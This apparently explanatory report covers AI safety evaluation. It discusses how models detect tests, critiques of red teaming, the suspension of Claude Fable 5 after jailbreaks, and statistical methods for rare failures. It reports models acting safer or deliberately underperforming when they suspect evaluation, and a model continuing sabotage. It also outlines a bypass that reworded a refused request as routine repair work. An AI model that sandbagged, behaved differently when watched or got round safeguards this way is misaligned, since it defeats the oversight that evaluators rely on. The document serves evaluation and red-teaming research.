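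These scores depend on the transcripts and questions used. Every model, regardless of developer, judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability. Their results therefore show what a model can do when asked, but a model may never consider whether it is being tested without a prompt, or may not act on its suspicion.

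Several experiments suggest that models do sometimes act on it:

- Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave a model a memory. It then recognised tests more often and scored higher on safety.
- Anthropic weakened signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI.
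- In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a Qwen model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it took the test to be about its abilities than when it took it to be about its limits.

Test awareness doesn't always make models behave better. Microsoft's *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes an experiment that strengthened or weakened test awareness inside several open models. This changed their safety behaviour significantly, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

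Looking safer can also be misleading. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that when models were told they were being evaluated, they distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but underperformed slightly more. In a test for dangerous abilities, underperformance makes a model look safer than it is.

The main counter-evidence comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which found only a weak connection in open models between how well a model detects tests and how much its behaviour changes. The study examined behaviour in depth in just one model, so it does little to rule out a strong effect in others. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat Opus 4.6's 89% as a measure of how wrong its safety results are.

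Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it recognized a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but cautions that they may have noticed without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained on documents about how safety tests work, then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

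A model's ability to recognise tests matters less when the test is whether it refuses harmful requests. A criminal's request for help with a weapon can look just like a tester's, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test may well refuse the criminal too. The problem is more serious in tests of what a model does on its own initiative. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When it placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A model that recognised these tests might have behaved better than it would in real use, and the institute lists growing test awareness among the limits of its results. Tests built from real conversations might be harder to recognise.

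### The charge of security theater

Because there are so many ways to misread a result, a company can truthfully announce that experts attacked its model and still tell the public very little. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

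A study of six early adversarial testing exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, found that the goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Members of the public who were paid to do the testing had limited time and tended to return to whatever kinds of harm were easiest to produce, so harder ones might not get tested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong, and companies didn't disclose what their expert teams had cost.

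Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be useful, including when companies do it in private, but they object to using it to quiet regulators. They propose a list of questions for anyone running an exercise, such as which version the team will attack, whether its resources match a real attacker's, who will see the report, and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

Practitioners concede much of this. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a red teamer, acknowledges that two exercises on the same model can differ completely in scope, access and length, and that a tester with limited time has to choose between examining one kind of attack closely and sampling many. The essay defends red teaming as a way to turn dangers nobody had thought of into dangers people can prepare for. That is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't help an outsider judge a company's claim to have done it.

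Attack results are better evidence when testers publish their threat models, budgets and null results, as FAR.AI did. It found that an attacker using its method against Claude Fable 5 would have to spend more than $14,000. Other people had already got past that model's safeguards, so it would have been wrong to call the model secure, but their success is compatible with FAR.AI's finding.

The charge is therefore much weaker against this kind of report than against the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied. Testers still can't safely publish working attacks, so outsiders have to trust them about the details. Publishing a budget also doesn't reveal how much risk the company had decided to accept before the testing began, which is one of the questions on Feffer and colleagues' list.

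## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model from Anthropic, offline because outside testers had got past some of its safeguards. It did so with export controls, which it had never before used to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic later accepted that the testers had got the model to do something its safeguards normally blocked, but disagreed with the government about how much that mattered.

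Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is so good at hacking that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe to sell to everyone because it had extra safeguards. Anyone who bypassed all of them would in effect have access to Mythos 5.

### From release to suspension

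Fable had done well in tests before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that a bug-bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on launch day that his team had taken only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes also worked for several steps of a malicious task that involved tool use. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

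Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a different bypass. Amazon promptly reported it to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

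Accounts of June 12 differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down and received no details of the threat.

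At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government hasn't published the order, so its exact reasoning is unknown. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

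### What Amazon's bypass produced

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description of Amazon's paper. Anthropic asked for her opinion, but she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic isn't paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked for ordinary repair work instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

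Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But people familiar with Amazon's concern said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use these programs to understand a flaw, but an attacker can use one as a starting point for an attack.

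Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable produced such code in one case. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models to find out how much this would help an attacker. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Weaker models could find the same flaws, which is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. The exercise didn't test whether the same rewording would unlock abilities in Fable that only a Mythos-class model has. Testing that would require code with much harder flaws. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it describes no such test.

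Officials seem to have worried more about those abilities than about the particular answers. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the danger is what the model could do once its safeguards fail, showing that a weaker model can match one set of answers is only partly reassuring. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

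Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that if every such finding justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. This argument is hard to rebut because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every system, but it doesn't settle whether a model with unusual hacking skills should meet a stricter standard.

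Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved and thought the problem wasn't unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value these tools than of how serious the bypass was.

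### The safety margin

Fable refused the researchers' first request partly because Anthropic had decided to block many requests that it considered harmless. The company's cybersecurity classifiers work with four categories of use, which Anthropic published after the model's return:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
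| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests, mostly in the bottom two rows, that Anthropic blocks anyway. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic made Fable's margin much wider than any earlier model's. At launch, Fable's classifiers for all subjects combined sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

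Anthropic also uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. In its June 30 post, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by then as minor.

Most of Amazon's finding fits that category, because other models could find the same flaws. The demonstration code is harder to classify, since Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The AI Security Institute's result fits even less well, because Davies described malicious answers and actions, which don't sound like harmless requests that a cautious filter caught. Anthropic may have judged that they gave attackers little extra help, but its post doesn't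 explain the classification.

A wide safety margin means that the model refuses more harmless requests, which gives testers more chances to get one answered, truthfully announce a jailbreak, and embarrass the developer. Such a jailbreak is still informative about the classifier, because rewording that gets a harmless request through might also work on a dangerous one.

### The new classifier and its cost

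Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the government's AI-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the first changes inadequate and asked for more, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The eventual fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the model may give information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure measures the classifier's recall on this known technique only, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones.

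When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the classifier barely limits an attacker on the tasks in Amazon's paper. It improves safety only if the bypass could also have given attackers access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic's published comparison didn't test whether it could.

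Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure. Even a small increase would be noticeable. If a programmer made 200 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of them, one more request each day would go to the weaker model. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make Fable worse for defenders, and the day after its return published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

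Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official said that CAISI had rejected the first changes. These accounts could both be true if the safeguards were much stronger than other companies' but still not strong enough for a model with Fable's abilities. Both accounts are secondhand and come from parties to the dispute, and neither includes test results.

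Anthropic's commitments to the government went beyond a classifier. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, notify the government of malicious activity and work with it on future releases. By contrast, Anthropic's pause on general releases in November was its own decision.

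### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale grades a jailbreak on four axes, and the last column of this table applies them to Amazon's finding.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
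|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | Zero, if judged by the answers in the paper |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort | Mixed: an easy request, then several manual steps |
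| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | High, because it was simple and soon public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's examples range from a CJS-4 public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack to a CJS-0 textbook exercise from common tutorials.

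If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's reading, the Amazon finding is therefore CJS-0. But if a grader gave it even one point for capability gain, its points for breadth, ease and discoverability would count too, and some of those are high. The rating depends almost entirely on whether the grader scores the answers in the paper, which weaker models could match, or the answers the technique might have drawn out of Fable on harder code. The draft describes capability gain as how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which doesn't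 make clear which of these to score.

Judging a jailbreak's severity by comparison with existing tools makes sense because attackers can switch models, but it also means the severity can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak. Once several companies sell models that can do the same dangerous thing, a jailbreak that unlocks it in any of them scores zero, even though attackers are better off than before.

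Anthropic is the scale's main author, and its model would be among the first scored. It proposed the scale just after its model was withdrawn for nearly three weeks over a finding that would probably be rated trivial on that scale. That doesn't make the method wrong, and Amazon's involvement in drafting it is some protection against bias. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide alone how quickly to fix them. The scale wouldn't change that, because its decisive score comes from the developer's own comparison.

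CNAS had suggested on June 26 that the government do the scoring. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS also considers what attackers can already get elsewhere, but has no rule that automatically sets the score to zero. The second criterion would distinguish a jailbreak that gets one question answered from one that allows the multi-step hacking the AI Security Institute sometimes achieved.

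More developers now back a scale for grading jailbreaks. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's axes. Developers would still be grading their own products.

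### Other jailbreaks and the record of use

Like Amazon, 0DIN, a bug-bounty firm that also promotes its own scanning tool, got past Fable's safeguards. It ran a collection of known jailbreaks and found 11 that worked. It had found 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable was much harder to break, though the suspension cut the testing short and more jailbreaks may have worked on Fable. The count doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

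No claim of a universal jailbreak had held up by the time Fable returned. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found one, and FAR.AI searched for one in July without success. The AI Security Institute's partial success is still reason to doubt that Fable could resist a well-equipped team for long. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Tests prompted both the suspension and the demand for a better fix. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supported its argument that the suspension was unnecessary, but the government lifted the controls only after the company built a new classifier. Records of real use seem to have played little part in these decisions, and no official quoted by Axios cited an attack carried out with Fable.

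Anthropic had some evidence from monitoring. It required all customers, including businesses, to let it keep their Fable traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate new jailbreaks. After a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable hadn't written some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources. SecurityWeek reports that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material.

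Such a review could have caught an obvious attack, but it was poorly suited to the kind of bypass Amazon reported, because a request to repair code looks much the same whoever sends it. Fable had also been on sale for only three days when the government acted.

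## Estimating rare failures from tests and traffic

Anthropic reviewed how people had used Fable and found no dangerous material. A search that finds no failures limits how common they can be, though it doesn't prove that there are none. A short calculation gives the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

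(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

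Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it redo the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4 and gave no 4s, the rating for actions that seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such ratings on similar tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to about 55 a day at a million similar tasks a day.

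The older GPT-5.6 Sol also received no 4s on the same tasks, so the same bound applies to it. The test could distinguish the two models only on more common problems, where Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73.

### What the grader misses

These bounds assume that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only a share r of them, a clean record shows that r × p is below 3/n, so the bound becomes:

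p < 3 ÷ (r × n)

If a grader catches 80% of failures, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3.75 million trials with no detected failures. If it catches 50%, it takes six million. A large company could afford that many trials. Determining the grader's recall is harder, because nobody can measure how well it catches a kind of failure that has never occurred.

A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers will produce about 300 false alarms in three million, and someone has to read them all before concluding that the record contains no failures.

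*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit of about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real traffic, which found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit could detect every instance, this result would put the rate of any one new kind below 0.43 per 100,000 replies. But the OpenAI researchers faced the recall problem, and assumed only that the audit would detect a behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

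For a behaviour to have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times, its expected count must be about 15.7. Williams and colleagues also allowed for up to ten different new behaviours, which raised the figure to 20. They could therefore rule out only behaviours more common than 2.86 per 100,000, a bound nearly seven times weaker than the one from the rule of three. This bound also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have caught one earlier problem, which was fairly common.

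### Fifty attempts at 1.4%

Someone who wants a system to fail can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In Gray Swan's November benchmark, a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 13% in 10 attempts, 51% in 50, and 76% in 100.

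But 1.4% is an average over many different requests, and it can arise in very different ways. The table shows three hypothetical models. In the middle two columns, the attacker picks requests at random.

| How the 1.4% arises | One request, sent 50 times | 50 requests, sent once each | The best request, sent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1.4% of the time | 51% | 51% | 1.4% |
| One request in ten works 14% of the time, and the others never work | 10% | 51% | 14% |
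| 14 requests in 1,000 always work, and the others never work | 1.4% | 51% | 100% |

The formula gives an upper limit on the chance of success for someone who picks a request at random and keeps repeating it, and their real chance may be far lower. The formula's result can be far too low for someone who already knows which request works.

Attempts also affect one another. A person who reads a refusal can write a better request next time, and the company may end the series by banning the account after the tenth try. Differences between attackers matter too. Only about a quarter of the participants in Gray Swan's November competition ever succeeded, although at the average success rate anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many participants may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably explains part of the gap.

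For the same reason, results for a few attempts are hard to extrapolate to many. OpenAI reports that attackers who hid instructions in content that GPT-6 Astra read had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario. For 100 attempts, the chance could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 45%. It would be about 45% if every scenario were equally hard, and 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest.

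Real requests vary widely, and wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without attempting jailbreaks, and the chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

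### Making rare failures easier to sample

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people now use language models so heavily that events nobody saw during development are likely to occur after release. Running billions of tests would be too expensive, so researchers try to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal computations, which pushes it toward harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate is the average weight across all sampled answers, with harmless answers counted as zero.

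Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely to come from it as from the normal model. The estimate is:

(100 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 2,000) = 1 in 10,000

Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure a rate that low with any precision. In tests on small open models, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate the rate if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the normal model does.

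Another approach reaches rare failures in stages and needs only the model's answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those that produce the worst behaviour, say the worst tenth. They generate variations on these, discard any that behave less badly than the cutoff, and keep the worst tenth again. If 20% of the prompts in the fourth batch cross the line that counts as a severe failure, the estimated probability is:

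0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 5,000

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Software generated the prompts by converting random numbers into words, so they don't resemble what people type. The results are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the researchers warn against reading them as rates of failure in real use.

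### Forecasting from near misses

Both methods work by producing failures, which might be unwise if the failures are dangerous enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures from tests that may not have produced any. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes between two queries that were both refused when one had a 1 in 100 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other had a 1 in 100 million chance.

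The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, whereas p can't go above 1.
3. Rank the scores. The tenth-highest of 1,000, for example, marks roughly the top 1% of queries.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher on the other.
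5. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

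In a simplified example, a company tests 1,000 queries. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the query that marks the top 1% has a 1 in a million chance. A straight line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of queries | Expected chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
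| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the company had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet after release, it should expect some user to write a query that gets a harmful answer one time in 15.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling thousands of answers.

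The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller test, in which the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale words.

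The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which was true in these experiments because the researchers split one large set into two. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, so a forecast for billions of queries from a test of 1,000 would go well beyond anything they checked.

### The forecast on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that were labelled toxic in a public collection of chats. They estimated the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

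They explain this by splitting the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise, which usually makes the forecast too high and may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. The second arises if the scores don't follow a straight line, and it can push the forecast either way. The third arises when the test set lacks some rare kind of query that turns up after release, and it always pushes the forecast too low.

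Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, which software had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolating from a line fitted to the results on ordinary prompts gives no information about how the model responds to the dangerous kind.

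A larger test set would help, but only until the deployment also grows. When the researchers drew test prompts only from the mildest category, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also proved that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of queries can have very different worst cases even when they are almost identical by standard statistical measures.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The method hasn't been tried on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model might also learn to score well on the chosen measure without becoming safer. They checked for this by sampling longer replies, and found no leaks from the retrained models.

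Other follow-ups improve the forecast's inputs. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than the chance that it gives one chosen sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate a single query's elicitation probability, which could be used in the forecast.

### Predicting from past traffic

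A company can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by testing on real conversations, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-5.6 rewrite the final replies of past chats. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates predicted this way for several earlier GPT-5 models with the actual rates after release, and the predictions were usually within a factor of two to five.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that served real users, which they have since corrected. Changes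 in what users asked had much less effect, which gives some support to the assumption that ordinary users ask for similar things from one release to the next.

Assuming that rates would not change was also a strong method. The simulation beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, though among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, it did better in 8. None of this helps much with very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including.

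### Failure rates too low to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in flight software, where a common target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a program meets this target. By the rule of three, testing would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the program and 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

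A system that combines several less reliable parts can fail much less often than any one of them if their failures are independent. For example, if two programs each fail independently once in 1,000 uses and the system fails only when both do, it fails once in a million uses. But Butler and Finelli pointed to experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Testing whether two programs are independent enough takes about as long as testing the whole system. The same problem applies to a model's refusal training and the filter that guards the model, since a strange enough request may get past both.

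Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with almost no prior opinion about a system should believe after it has run for a time t without failing. The chance that it survives a further time s is:

t ÷ (t + s)

Without other reasons to trust a system, a year with no failures gives only a 50% chance that the next year will also have none. Reaching 99% confidence in the next year would take 99 years without a failure. Someone with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, such as a careful development process or a mathematical proof, and concluded that none could justify confidence in rates as low as one failure in a billion hours.

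These arguments apply only to extremely low failure rates. Testing can show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, which may be enough where failures do little harm.

### Driverless miles

Driverless cars are the best-known attempt to collect this kind of evidence on public roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives:

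3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

The cars would have to drive all of those miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper bound on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach at the time but no longer does. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, about 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace it would reach 275 million around December 2026, but it has since expanded to more cities and has probably passed that mark already.

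In January 2025, however, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate in the calculation also counts the deaths of people who did nothing wrong. Counting this one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can estimate their rate sooner. From 56.7 million miles of driving data, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo researchers, estimated that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes. The miles also come from a limited set of cities and many versions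 of the software, and an update could introduce a fault that was absent during the earlier miles.

A popular chatbot collects trials far faster. At a million questions a day, it would take three days to reach the three million that the rule of three requires for a rate of one in a million. But a harmful answer is harder to notice than a fatal crash, because it may look like any other answer until someone checks it. In both cases, the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

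### When an attacker chooses the input

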